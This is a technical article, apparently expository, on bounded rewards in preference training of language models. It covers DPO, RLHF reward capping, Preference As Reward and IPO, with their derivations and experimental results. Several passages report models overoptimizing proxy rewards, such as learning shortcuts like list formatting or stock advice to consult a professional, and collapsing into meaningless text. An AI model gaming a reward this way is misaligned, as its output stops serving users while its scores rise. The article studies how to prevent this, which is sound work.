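# Bounded targets in preference losses as an offline version of reward capping

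## Preference training and the implicit reward

Preference training makes a language model more likely to produce the kinds of answers people prefer. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and record which one people prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first fit a reward model, which gives each answer a numerical score, and then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. Offline methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO) skip the separate reward model and train the language model on a fixed set of pairs.

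Both RLHF and DPO can over-optimize. One remedy in RLHF is reward capping, which limits the reward an answer can receive, either with a hard ceiling or with a curve that flattens out. DPO has no explicit reward to cap, but researchers have bounded its loss function in several ways that resemble a cap. They don't yet know how well these bounds stop a model from overfitting to preferences that look certain, or which benefits of capping they preserve. Both questions depend on the implicit reward, a quantity that comes from the derivation of DPO.

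### From comparisons to a reward

A preference dataset is a list of triples: a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. Annotators often grade on a finer scale. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an eight-point scale that developers collapsed to a binary label before training. The preferred answer need not be correct, only judged better than the rejected one. In most popular datasets for offline training, a strong language model now picks the preferred answer instead of a person. For two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the developers took preferred answers from a model with 32 billion parameters and rejected ones from a model with 0.6 billion.

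Pairs built that way leave little doubt about the winner. A shortage of labels can make other pairs look just as clear-cut. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) points out that practical datasets often have only one annotation per pair, or at most a few. With one annotation, the preferred answer has won every recorded comparison. A preference is near-deterministic when one answer always or almost always wins, whether in truth or only in the few labels available.

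To get from wins to scores, most of these methods assume the Bradley-Terry model. Each answer has a reward r(x, y), and the probability that one answer beats another is the sigmoid of the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

When two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward answer a 73% chance, a gap of 2.2 gives 90%, and a gap of 4.6 gives 99%. The gap is the logarithm of the odds, which has no upper limit, so a preference of exactly 100% requires an infinite gap. Adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes no probability, because only the differences between rewards matter.

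A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. Developers fit it by maximum likelihood, minimizing the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over the dataset. According to Lambert, they usually make a single pass through the data, because more passes lead to overfitting.

The second stage of RLHF maximizes expected reward minus a penalty for change:

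E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training (called the "policy" in reinforcement learning), and the expectation is over answers that π generates. The reference policy π_ref is the model before preference training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over answers from π, of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)). It is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities and grows as they diverge. The KL coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the answers it was trained on, and without a penalty the policy can collapse to a few high-reward answers.

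This objective has an exact solution. Since the KL divergence is itself an average over answers from π, the whole objective for one prompt is the average of r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)). Now define a new distribution by reweighting the reference policy:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting π* into the objective turns it into β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). Only the last term depends on π, and it reaches its maximum of zero when π = π*. The optimal policy is therefore the reference policy with every answer reweighted by its reward. Increasing an answer's reward by β multiplies its weight by e, about 2.72, so when β is small, even small differences in reward change the weights a lot.

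The formula is not practical to use directly for generating text, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. RLHF instead approximates the solution by having the policy generate answers, scoring them with the reward model, and updating the policy with an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO).

### The DPO loss and the log-ratio margin

Rafailov and colleagues used the same formula in reverse. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

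r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The awkward term β log Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt. Bradley-Terry probabilities depend only on the difference between two rewards, so the term cancels. What remains of the difference is β times a quantity h, the log-ratio margin:

h = log(π*(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − log(π*(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x))

The last step puts βh into the loss for reward models, with the model in training, π, in place of the unknown optimum π*. The result is the DPO loss for one pair:

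L = −log σ(βh)

Minimizing the DPO loss requires only the probabilities that two models assign to answers already in the dataset, with no reward model or sampling. The implicit reward of an answer is β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)), and DPO fits this reward to the comparisons just as the first stage of RLHF fits an explicit one. The term β log Z(x) can be left out because two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy.

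Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.02 and the rejected answer 0.04, and that training moves them to 0.03 and 0.02. (Real answers are far less probable, but only the ratios count.) With β = 0.1:

| Answer | Reference policy | After training | Log-ratio | Implicit reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preferred | 0.02 | 0.03 | +0.405 | +0.041 |
| Rejected | 0.04 | 0.02 | −0.693 | −0.069 |

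The margin h is 0.405 + 0.693 = 1.10, the logarithm of 3, so training has tripled the odds of the preferred answer against the rejected one. The implicit rewards differ by βh = 0.11, so the implied probability that the preferred answer wins is only 53%. The loss has fallen from 0.693, its value at h = 0, to 0.640. An implied probability of 90% requires βh = 2.2 and therefore h = 22, which means multiplying the odds by 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. A small shift per token is enough to do this, because the log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens (the word fragments that a language model handles). For two answers of 200 tokens each, the average shift needed is about 0.055 per token.

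The margin does not determine the level of either probability. If training had instead cut the probability of the preferred answer from 0.02 to 0.006 and that of the rejected answer from 0.04 to 0.004, h would again be the logarithm of 3 and the loss would be identical, although the preferred answer had lost 70% of its probability. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that DPO and one of its bounded variants both control the ratio between the two answers' probabilities without keeping either probability near its reference value.

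How strongly a pair affects the model depends on the slope of the loss. The gradient raises log π(y⁺ | x) and lowers log π(y⁻ | x), both with weight β · σ(−βh). At the start of training, σ(−βh) is one half. It falls to 0.1 when the implied probability of the preferred answer reaches 90%, and to 0.01 at 99%. Because it never reaches zero, each pair's gradient keeps pushing that pair's margin upward, more and more weakly, for as long as training lasts.

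DPO and its variants are widely used because they are simple to run and need little compute. Lambert lists Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 among the models trained with them, and judges that reinforcement learning performs slightly better in controlled comparisons. Lambert also considers the choice among offline losses far less important than the starting model and the data, which suggests that changing the loss may not help much.

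### Overoptimization

A reward model is a proxy for human judgment, fitted to a limited number of comparisons. Overoptimization is further training that raises the proxy's score, or more generally improves the training objective, while the answers get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in an artificial setting where they knew the true score. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human annotators and labeled 100,000 pairs, always in favor of the answer it scored higher. The researchers fitted smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to those labels. They then optimized against the proxies with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers from a language model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

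As optimization went on, the true score rose, peaked and declined, even while the proxy score kept improving. Plotted against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the true score followed simple curves:

Best-of-n sampling: d(a − b · d)

Reinforcement learning: d(a − b · log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy's size and its training data. Under the best-of-n formula, quality peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Moving away from the reference policy therefore improves quality at first and then reduces it, which is the usual pattern of overoptimization.

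In these experiments, quality depended only on how far the policy had moved, and a stronger KL penalty only made it stop sooner. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. Where the result holds, a larger β has no benefit beyond that of early stopping, which is one reason to consider changing the reward itself.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with a toy case. A reference policy produces three answers with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%, and their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy reward mixes true quality with a spurious feature and rates the rare third answer highest. It is still a good guide among the common answers, and it correlates positively with quality across the reference policy. Under the closed-form optimum, a large β reweights the answers gently, and average quality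 rises above its initial 0.743 because the positive correlation dominates. As β approaches zero, nearly all the probability moves to the third answer and average quality falls to 0.4.

Optimizing an imperfect proxy does not always make true quality rise and then fall. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy's errors are independent of true quality and well behaved (for example, if both are normally distributed), true quality keeps rising with the proxy score, but more slowly than the score does. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) adds the simplest counterexample, a proxy that is wrong by the same constant everywhere and so ranks all answers correctly. Optimization can also bring steady improvement, immediate decline, or a decline followed by recovery, depending on which behaviors the errors favor.

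The amount of preference data limits how high the peak can be. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) models training as selecting the best of many candidates based on M comparisons, while staying within a KL divergence of K from the reference policy. The largest possible gain in quality then grows roughly as √min(K, log M). At first it rises with the square root of K, as in the earlier experiments. Once K passes about log M, the comparisons contain no more useful information, and moving further from the reference policy adds risk with no possible gain. The theory alone predicts a plateau, and whether quality then falls depends on the proxy's errors.

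To test the dependence on M, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label between 600 and 300,000 pairs, then fitted much smaller proxies to the labels. The formula accounted for 97 to 99% of the variation in peak quality with noise-free labels and about 95 to 96% with noisy ones. More data helps slowly, because going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 40%. The tests used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled answers, without training a policy, so the evidence bears more on the proxy than on the training process.

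Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but poorly on new examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimized model does improve on its metric, but the metric is an imperfect measure of the goal. The distinction is less clear in offline preference training, because a single step both fits the implicit reward and moves the policy toward it. When DPO keeps widening the margin on a pair whose only label is wrong, it both overfits to that label and raises an implicit reward that no longer tracks quality. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the decline in quality at large distances from the reference policy also occurs with DPO.

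### What "bounded" can mean in an offline loss

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) write several offline losses as g(βh), where each method uses a different g. DPO uses −log σ, which grows without limit as h becomes more negative and approaches its minimum only as h goes to infinity. Its slope never reaches zero. Researchers use the word "bounded" for three different changes to this function.

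A bounded target is a finite margin at which a pair's loss is lowest. Identity preference optimization (IPO) uses such a target. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) writes the IPO loss as (h − 1/(2β))², where h is the margin. The loss rises again once βh exceeds 1/2, so training reduces any margin above that point.

A bounded loss cannot exceed a fixed limit. For example, 1 − σ(βh) stays below 1 however badly the model ranks a pair, but its minimum is still at an infinite margin.

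A clipped log-ratio is constant past a threshold, so its gradient there is zero and the pair stops increasing its own margin. If training on other pairs increases that margin further, clipping does not reduce it.

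## Capped and sigmoid-shaped rewards in RLHF

Reward capping changes RLHF only by applying a function to the reward model's scores before the reinforcement learning algorithm uses them. An increasing function keeps the ranking of the answers but changes the gaps between their rewards. The gaps matter because, at the optimum of the KL-penalized objective, each additional β of reward multiplies an answer's weight by e.

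The simplest cap is a hard ceiling, min(r, c). Suppose three answers have rewards of 1, 5 and 9, and β = 1. Without a ceiling, the optimal policy multiplies the third answer's probability by e⁴, or about 55, relative to the second. With a ceiling of 5, the second and third answers both have a reward of 5, so they keep the proportions they had under the reference policy. Raising an answer's score above 5 earns no further reward.

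*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares a range of these functions and proposes a new one, Preference As Reward (PAR). In the table below, r is the reward model's score, μ and s are the running mean and standard deviation of scores during training, r_min and r_max are the running minimum and maximum, and r_ref is the score of a reference answer to the same prompt.

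| Method | Transformed reward | Lower limit | Upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard ceiling | min(r, c) | none | c |
| Mean and deviation scaling | (r − μ)/s | none | none |
| Running clip | r, limited to the range from μ − s to μ + s | μ − s (moves) | μ + s (moves) |
| Min-max scaling | (r − r_min)/(r_max − r_min) | 0 | 1 |
| Log-sigmoid-centered | log σ(r − r_ref) | none | 0 |
| PAR | σ(r − r_ref), averaged over reference answers | 0 | 1 |

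Only min-max scaling and PAR have fixed upper and lower limits. Bounding rewards this way was already common practice. Lambert lists scaling scores to between 0 and 1 as an implementation detail that can make training more stable.

### The log-sigmoid transform

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived the log-sigmoid-centered transform from a definition of what training should achieve. They count an answer as good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of this is p = σ(r − r_ref). The trained model should then behave like the reference policy restricted to good answers, which means weighting each answer by p. With an exponent to adjust the strength, the target is

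π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · p^(1/β)

Since p^(1/β) = exp(log p / β), this target is the optimum of the KL-penalized objective with reward log p = log σ(r − r_ref).

If two answers beat the reference answer 99% and 99.9% of the time, their raw rewards differ by 2.3. With β = 1, the raw reward multiplies the odds of the better answer by ten, while the transformed reward multiplies them by 1.01. Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can reliably tell two such answers apart. If it can't, the factor of ten mostly amplifies noise. Far below the reference answer, log σ(z) is close to z, so the transform barely changes the raw reward. Training therefore concentrates on improving poor answers.

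The reference answer determines where the curve flattens. For helpfulness, the researchers sampled 64 answers per prompt from the reference policy and used an estimate of their 85th-percentile reward. For harmlessness, they used variations of "I can't answer that". They trained a small PaLM 2 model with PPO for 20,000 steps, using a reward model with 220 million parameters and many values of β. Models trained on the transformed reward had a higher win rate at every KL divergence according to two evaluators not used in training, a larger reward model and a prompted PaLM 2 model. Gao and colleagues had found that a stronger KL penalty only made the policy stop sooner on the same curve, whereas transforming the reward improved the curve itself. Shortcuts that models learned from raw rewards, such as formatting answers as lists or advising the user to consult a professional, were much less common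 with the transform.

Neither half of the transform improved results alone. Subtracting r_ref without the log-sigmoid made no difference, as expected in theory, because it shifts every reward for a prompt equally. Applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting r_ref gave worse results than using the raw reward. Bradley-Terry rewards have an arbitrary offset for each prompt, so a curve that flattens at the same score everywhere, like a hard ceiling, limits the reward too early on some prompts and too late on others.

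The transform also helps when training has more than one goal. Suppose one answer beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another beats it 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Their summed raw rewards are equal, but with β = 1, summed log-sigmoid rewards favor the balanced answer by a factor of 1.8. This is because the sum of the log-probabilities is the log of the probability that an answer beats the reference on both goals, if the judgments are independent. This preference for balance accounts for part of the gain in the experiments that combined the two goals, so those results are weaker evidence about capping than the tests with one goal.

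### Preference As Reward

PAR uses the probability p itself as the reward instead of its logarithm:

r_PAR = (1/M) · Σ σ(r − r_ref,m), summed over M reference answers

The reference answers come from the reference policy. PAR gives a reward of 0.5 to an answer that scores the same as its reference. An answer that scores 4.6 higher receives 0.99, so further increases in the score can add at most 0.01. PAR and the log-sigmoid transform behave similarly for good answers but differ for bad ones. When an answer's chance of beating the reference drops from 1% to 0.1%, the reward falls by 2.3 under the log-sigmoid transform but by only 0.009 under PAR.

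Fu and colleagues justify the sigmoid by arguing that the reward should be bounded and should rise quickly at first, then level off gradually. The sigmoid is steepest at zero, where training begins because the policy starts as a copy of the reference policy.

The main experiments used Gemma2-2B, an open 2-billion-parameter model, and UltraFeedback, a dataset of compared answers with about 33,000 training examples left after filtering. The reward model agreed with the recorded preference on about 70% of test pairs, which leaves many errors for the policy to exploit. PPO training used β = 0.005 and ten reference answers per prompt. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, then compared the trained policy's answers with the reference policy's.

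They tested the first principle by running PPO on the raw reward for two epochs (passes through the data), varying the KL coefficient β and imposing reward ceilings such as min(r, 5.0). Raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 limited overoptimization, increasing the win rate while reducing the proxy reward. Lowering the ceiling had the same effect.

The test of the second principle suggests that the position of the bound matters as much as its existence. One alternative was a steeper sigmoid shifted to the right, which rises fastest at a centered score of 3, equivalent to a 95% chance of beating the reference. It has the same limits of 0 and 1 as PAR, but training with it was slower at first and led to overoptimization later. Fu and colleagues found that the reward model's preference probability tracked the judged win rate only up to about 0.8, so the shifted curve gives the strongest incentive where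 the reward model may no longer be reliable.

Centering mattered as much for PAR as for the log-sigmoid transform. The uncentered sigmoid σ(r) did much worse, and one reference answer worked about as well as ten.

The researchers then compared the methods on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark where a judge compares each answer with a baseline. Its length-controlled win rate adjusts for answer length.

| Reward used in PPO | Length-controlled win rate |
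| --- | --- |
| PAR | 70.8% |
| Min-max scaling | 67.0% |
| Log-sigmoid-centered | 47.6% |
| Unshaped | 0.1% |
| Running clip | 0.0% |

A win rate near zero means that the model had broken down. When a user asked the unshaped model for slides on chip design in aerospace, for example, it produced a meaningless string of technical and celestial terms. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR has only a limited effect on the win rate of the best checkpoint. Stopping the unshaped run at the right moment would have avoided most of the damage. PAR lengthens the period in which stopping is safe, but Fu and colleagues still expect overoptimization if training goes on long enough.

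The result for the log-sigmoid transform is harder to interpret because the transform succeeded in the earlier work. Wang and colleagues tried many values of β, while the comparison with PAR fixed it at 0.005. The log-sigmoid reward also has no lower limit, and its 85th-percentile reference makes it flatten at higher scores than PAR does. These differences may explain the result, but the benchmark did not test them separately.

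### Why the running clip failed

The running clip did no better than the unshaped reward, probably because its limits depend on the policy's own recent scores. Suppose the scores start with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the ceiling is 1. If training raises the mean to 3 and leaves the spread unchanged, the ceiling becomes 4 and the floor becomes 2. An answer that scores 1 used to receive the maximum reward and now receives the minimum. At each stage the model can still gain by moving toward the top of the current window, which then moves up again, so the reward is bounded within each batch but not over the whole run.

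The critic, a network that PPO trains to predict rewards, must also track this shifting scale. PAR avoids this problem because its reference answers come from a fixed model.

Min-max scaling has running limits too, but its output always lies between 0 and 1. While the extremes don't change, it divides the reward by the range R = r_max − r_min and subtracts a constant. At the optimum, dividing the reward by R is equivalent to multiplying the KL coefficient β by R. With a range of 20, for example, β = 0.005 would act like β = 0.1 on the raw reward. The good result from min-max scaling may therefore come from a stronger KL penalty instead of a cap. The scaling function never flattens, and each new record score extends the range. When Fu and colleagues continued training for a second epoch, the win rate under min-max scaling declined while PAR's stayed high.

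Earlier experiments found similar results. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model with PPO. With the standard settings, the proxy reward kept rising while answers became longer and more formulaic, and human judges saw no matching improvement. Normalizing and clipping the rewards made training more stable. But even with a tight clipping range of 0.3, the KL divergence and the other warning signs kept rising slowly, and the researchers concluded that the same collapse would probably occur in a longer run.

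### Other base models and algorithms

A further set of tests used HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations labeled for helpfulness, with four base models and four training algorithms. Besides PPO and DPO, these included advantage actor–critic (A2C), a simpler relative of PPO that also has a critic, and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has none. GRPO generates several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. GPT-5-nano judged the win rates against the reference policy. Fu and colleagues report the following outcomes for the three algorithms that use a reward:

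| Base model | PPO | A2C | GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma2-2B | Unshaped declined after about 10,000 steps; PAR kept improving | Unshaped fell to 0.40; PAR stayed near 0.74 | Both stable |
| Gemma2-9B | Unshaped fell to 0; PAR stable | Unshaped fell to 0; PAR stable, with modest gains | Both declined slightly late in training |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Unshaped collapsed; PAR stayed above 0.6 | Both stable | Unshaped fell from 0.68 to 0.52; PAR ended near 0.62 |
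| Qwen3-4B-Base | Both improved | Both stable, with little gain | Unshaped reached 0.84 and PAR 0.81 |

PAR prevented the worst failures but gave no clear advantage where the unshaped reward was already stable. On Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, it did slightly worse. The researchers suggest that this model's earlier training on reasoning made it less sensitive to the shape of the reward.

To check the automated judge, GPT-5-nano, two of the paper's authors rated 200 pairs of answers from the PPO run with PAR on Gemma2-2B. They preferred the trained model in 70.0% and 71.5% of pairs, close to GPT-5-nano's 68.5%. They agreed with each other on 78% of pairs and with GPT-5-nano on about 75%. The average win rate looks trustworthy, although individual verdicts are noisy. The check covered only models trained with PAR, so it does not directly confirm the gap between PAR and other methods.

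All the tests used dialogue preference data. The paper leaves open whether the benefits extend to reasoning tasks and how quickly the shaped reward should rise and level off.

### What a bounded reward guarantees at the optimum

A bounded reward limits how much the optimal policy can raise an answer's probability above its probability under the reference policy. The closed-form optimum multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β)/Z(x), where Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over answers from the reference policy. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, exp(r/β) and Z(x) both lie between 1 and exp(1/β), so no answer's probability can grow by more than a factor of exp(1/β). Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, state the general version, with a maximum factor of exp(R_max/β) for rewards between 0 and R_max.

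With β = 0.005, the factor is exp(200), or about 7 × 10⁸⁶. PAR has a tighter limit. Two answers drawn from the reference policy are equally likely to beat each other, so the average PAR reward under that policy is 0.5, provided there are enough reference answers to average over. Because the exponential function is convex, Z(x) is then at least exp(1/(2β)), so the factor is at most exp(1/(2β)), or exp(100).

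Even a limit of exp(100) on how much the policy can multiply an answer's probability is almost no constraint. If the reference policy gives a 200-token answer an average probability of 61% per token, the whole answer has a probability of about exp(−100), and multiplying that by exp(100) would make the answer nearly certain. The limit on the KL divergence is similarly loose. The optimal policy must score at least as well as the reference policy on the penalized objective, and its PAR reward can be at most 0.5 higher, so the KL divergence is at most 0.5/0.005 = 100. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a policy trained on raw rewards already gave much the same advice in answer to different questions at a divergence of about 14.

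The limit on how far the optimal policy can move depends on the height of the reward cap divided by β, not on the cap alone. The same bounded reward would constrain the policy much more with a larger β. At β = 0.1, the tighter limit is exp(5), or about 148.

The maximum growth factor also depends on the form of the penalty. Huang and colleagues add a chi-squared term, which penalizes the average of the probability ratio π/π_ref instead of the average of its logarithm. The maximum is then roughly 1 + R_max/β. For rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.005, that is about 201 instead of exp(200).

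So the location of the optimum cannot explain why PAR's policies stayed stable, but the slope of the reward may partly explain it. A small increase in the raw score raises the PAR reward by only p(1 − p) times as much, so the same KL penalty counts for more relative to the reward. When p = 0.5, PAR acts locally like the raw reward with β = 0.02, four times the value actually used. When p = 0.99, the equivalent β is about 0.5. Some of PAR's advantage over the unshaped reward could therefore come from a stronger effective penalty, especially since raising β also helped the unshaped reward. Comparing policies at equal KL divergence, as Wang and colleagues did for their transform, controls for this.

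### The critic explanation

Fu and colleagues attribute much of PAR's stability to the critic. In PPO, the reward for an answer arrives only with its last token. For each partial answer, the critic predicts the return, which is the reward still to come minus the KL penalties. The advantage is the actual return minus this prediction, and PPO makes a token more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The critic learns by minimizing squared error, so an error of 10 produces a gradient ten times as large as an error of 1. On this account, very large rewards make the returns vary more, so the critic learns badly and its errors lead to overly aggressive policy updates.

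As evidence, the paper shows that the critic's loss is lower and smoother with PAR than with the unshaped reward. Part of that difference is automatic, because shrinking the rewards shrinks squared errors even if the critic's predictions are no better in relative terms. The paper also proves that, if every per-token reward is below 1 in absolute value, the variance of the return is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the factor that discounts later rewards. With the experiments' γ of 0.999, that limit is one million. A much tighter limit follows from the fact that only the last token receives the PAR reward, since a quantity between 0 and 1 cannot have a variance above 0.25. The unshaped reward has no comparable limit.

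The January 2026 version of the paper includes a second theorem, which is that the sigmoid minimizes the variance of the policy's updates. The theorem assumes the reward must equal σ(r − r_ref) on average, and shows that using this value directly is less noisy than replacing it with a random 0 or 1. It does not show that the sigmoid is better than other bounded functions.

*EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) independently supports the general mechanism. It splits the expected squared size of the critic's gradient into two parts, the squared prediction error and the variance of the return. As predictions improve, the variance becomes the larger part, and prompts with unusually variable returns dominate the updates. Measurements on a 9-billion-parameter model matched this pattern. Reweighting prompts to even out the noise, along with two other changes to the critic's training, kept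 PPO stable.

But a bounded reward is not enough to keep the critic stable. Zhou and colleagues also found instability on mathematics and search tasks where the reward takes only two values. One cause was truncation, when an answer reaches the length limit before it is finished. If training ignores truncated answers in both the policy and the critic, the policy learns to maximize its reward on completed answers but has no direct incentive to complete them, and capping the reward does not create one.

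A bounded reward does not guarantee a bounded update, because many implementations, including the PPO code used to test PAR, rescale advantages by their standard deviation. *R1-Reward* (2025) gives the example of a batch with 255 rewards of 1 and one reward of 0. After standardization, the 0 becomes about −16, which is large enough to destabilize training.

Standardization also complicates the comparison with GRPO. PAR's effect was generally smaller under GRPO, which fits the critic explanation. But GRPO divides rewards by the standard deviation within each group of answers, which undoes much of the flattening, so PAR would have had less influence whether or not a critic was involved. Suppose five answers have centered scores of 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5 and 6. PAR compresses them to between 0.982 and 0.998. After GRPO standardizes the group, the best answer has an advantage of about 1.07, compared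 with 1.41 for the raw scores.

Some of the failures in these results were not overoptimization. In the most severe collapses under PPO and A2C, the proxy reward eventually fell along with the win rate, so the algorithm was failing even at its own objective. GRPO, which has no critic, showed no such collapse, so a failing critic is a plausible cause. It cannot explain the results for Llama 3.1 8B, where A2C was stable and GRPO overoptimized. PAR still reduced the damage under GRPO, so at least some of its benefit does not depend on a critic. PAR may also help because the reward model is poorly calibrated above a preference probability of 0.8, and PAR leaves little to gain from pushing scores further into that region.

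Removing the critic does not always make training more stable. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) reports that policy-gradient methods without a critic were less stable than PPO in its experiments.

### PAR beside DPO

Fu and colleagues state that reward shaping does not apply to DPO, which has no explicit reward signal, but a similar change to the loss may still be possible. PAR's reward is the probability of beating a reference answer, and identity preference optimization starts from the same kind of reward to derive an offline loss with a finite target. Because DPO has no critic to stabilize, an offline version of capping could reproduce only the benefits that come from weakening the incentive to pursue extreme scores.

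Ordinary DPO did well in the same tests, although PPO with PAR outperformed it on Gemma2-2B. On Gemma2-9B, DPO finished with a higher win rate than A2C or GRPO, with or without PAR. On Llama 3.1 8B, its win rate reached about 0.74, compared with about 0.62 for GRPO with PAR, even though its proxy reward was lower. On Qwen3-4B-Base, it reached about 0.77, ahead of A2C with PAR but behind GRPO with PAR, which reached 0.81.

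These DPO runs used only 20% of the training data for Gemma2-2B (roughly 8,600 pairs) and 10% for the other three models (roughly 4,300 pairs). DPO tends to keep widening the margin on pairs it already ranks correctly, but this would have had little time to cause harm in such short runs. The good results are therefore not evidence that DPO can do without a bound in longer training.

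## Identity preference optimization: the same finite target for every pair

If one answer to a prompt beats another every time people compare them, their Bradley-Terry reward gap is infinite. The optimal policy multiplies the odds between two answers by exp(gap/β), so the losing answer gets a probability of zero, however large β is. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) identified this as a weakness of both RLHF and DPO, and proposed identity preference optimization (IPO), an offline loss that gives every pair the same finite target.

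### Certainty from a few labels

The same problem appears in the DPO loss. If a fraction p of the labels on a pair favor one answer, the average loss at a margin of h for that answer is

−p log σ(βh) − (1 − p) log σ(−βh)

The slope of this loss is β(σ(βh) − p), which is zero when σ(βh) = p. The best margin is therefore h = logit(p)/β, where logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)). Doubling β halves the best margin when p is strictly between 0 and 1. At p = 1, the slope is negative at every finite margin, so the loss has no minimum for any β.

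Certain preferences may be rare, but a small sample of labels can easily be unanimous. If people prefer an answer 80% of the time, three independent labels all favor it 51% of the time (0.8³), and five do so 33% of the time. Azar and colleagues expect this to cause substantial overfitting in language models because there are so many possible prompts and answers. In the extreme case described by Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, each prompt has two answers and one label, and the policies that minimize the DPO loss do not depend on the reference policy, whatever the value of β.

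A reward model trained on the same unanimous labels also fits them best with infinite scores. Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF copes better because developers regularize the reward model, which then underfits the labels and gives finite scores. When the scores are finite, the KL penalty can still keep the policy close to the reference. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection. Its loss pushes the margin toward infinity, but developers can stop training early, while the margin may still be small. Hu and colleagues note that DPO-trained models do reflect the reference policy in practice, which they attribute to implicit constraints on training.

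### A general objective

Azar and colleagues treat RLHF and DPO as special cases of one objective. Let p(y, y′) be the probability that people prefer answer y to answer y′, and let π_data be the policy that generated the answers in the dataset. The objective is to maximize

E[Ψ(p(y, y′))] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y from π and y′ from π_data

Ψ (psi) can be any function that never decreases as the preference probability rises. The optimum has the same form as in ordinary RLHF, with an average of Ψ in place of the reward:

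π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(g(y)/β), where g(y) is the average of Ψ(p(y, y′)) over y′ from π_data

Setting Ψ to the logit function recovers the standard methods. Under the Bradley-Terry model, logit(p(y, y′)) = r(y) − r(y′), so g(y) is the reward r(y) minus a constant that does not affect the policy.

Ordinary RLHF and DPO therefore maximize the log-odds of winning. Raising an answer's chance of winning from 99% to 99.9% counts as much as raising it from 50% to 91%. Because the logit has no upper limit, a single pair in which one answer always wins can outweigh any KL penalty.

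A bounded Ψ fixes this, and the simplest choice is the identity, Ψ(p) = p. With it, the first of those improvements counts for 0.009 and the second for 0.41. The objective is then the policy's win rate against π_data minus the KL penalty. An answer's reward is its win rate against π_data, w(y), which lies between 0 and 1.

### From win rates to a squared loss

One way to maximize this objective would be to train a model that predicts w(y) and then use reinforcement learning. IPO aims for the same optimum using only the recorded labels. As in the derivation of DPO, taking logarithms of the closed-form optimum and subtracting one answer from the other gives the margin between them:

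h*(y, y′) = (w(y) − w(y′))/β

Two win rates differ by at most 1, so no margin at the optimum can exceed 1/β. A policy that satisfies this equation for every pair also minimizes the squared error

E[(h(y, y′) − (w(y) − w(y′))/β)²], with y and y′ both from π_data

Azar and colleagues prove that the minimizer is unique if π_data and π_ref can generate the same set of answers.

The win rates are unknown because each is an average over many comparisons and the dataset may hold only one label per pair. IPO therefore replaces the difference w(y) − w(y′) with the label, which is 1 if y won and 0 if it lost. For an individual pair, the label's average need not equal this difference. If two evenly matched answers have equal win rates, the difference is 0 but the label averages one half.

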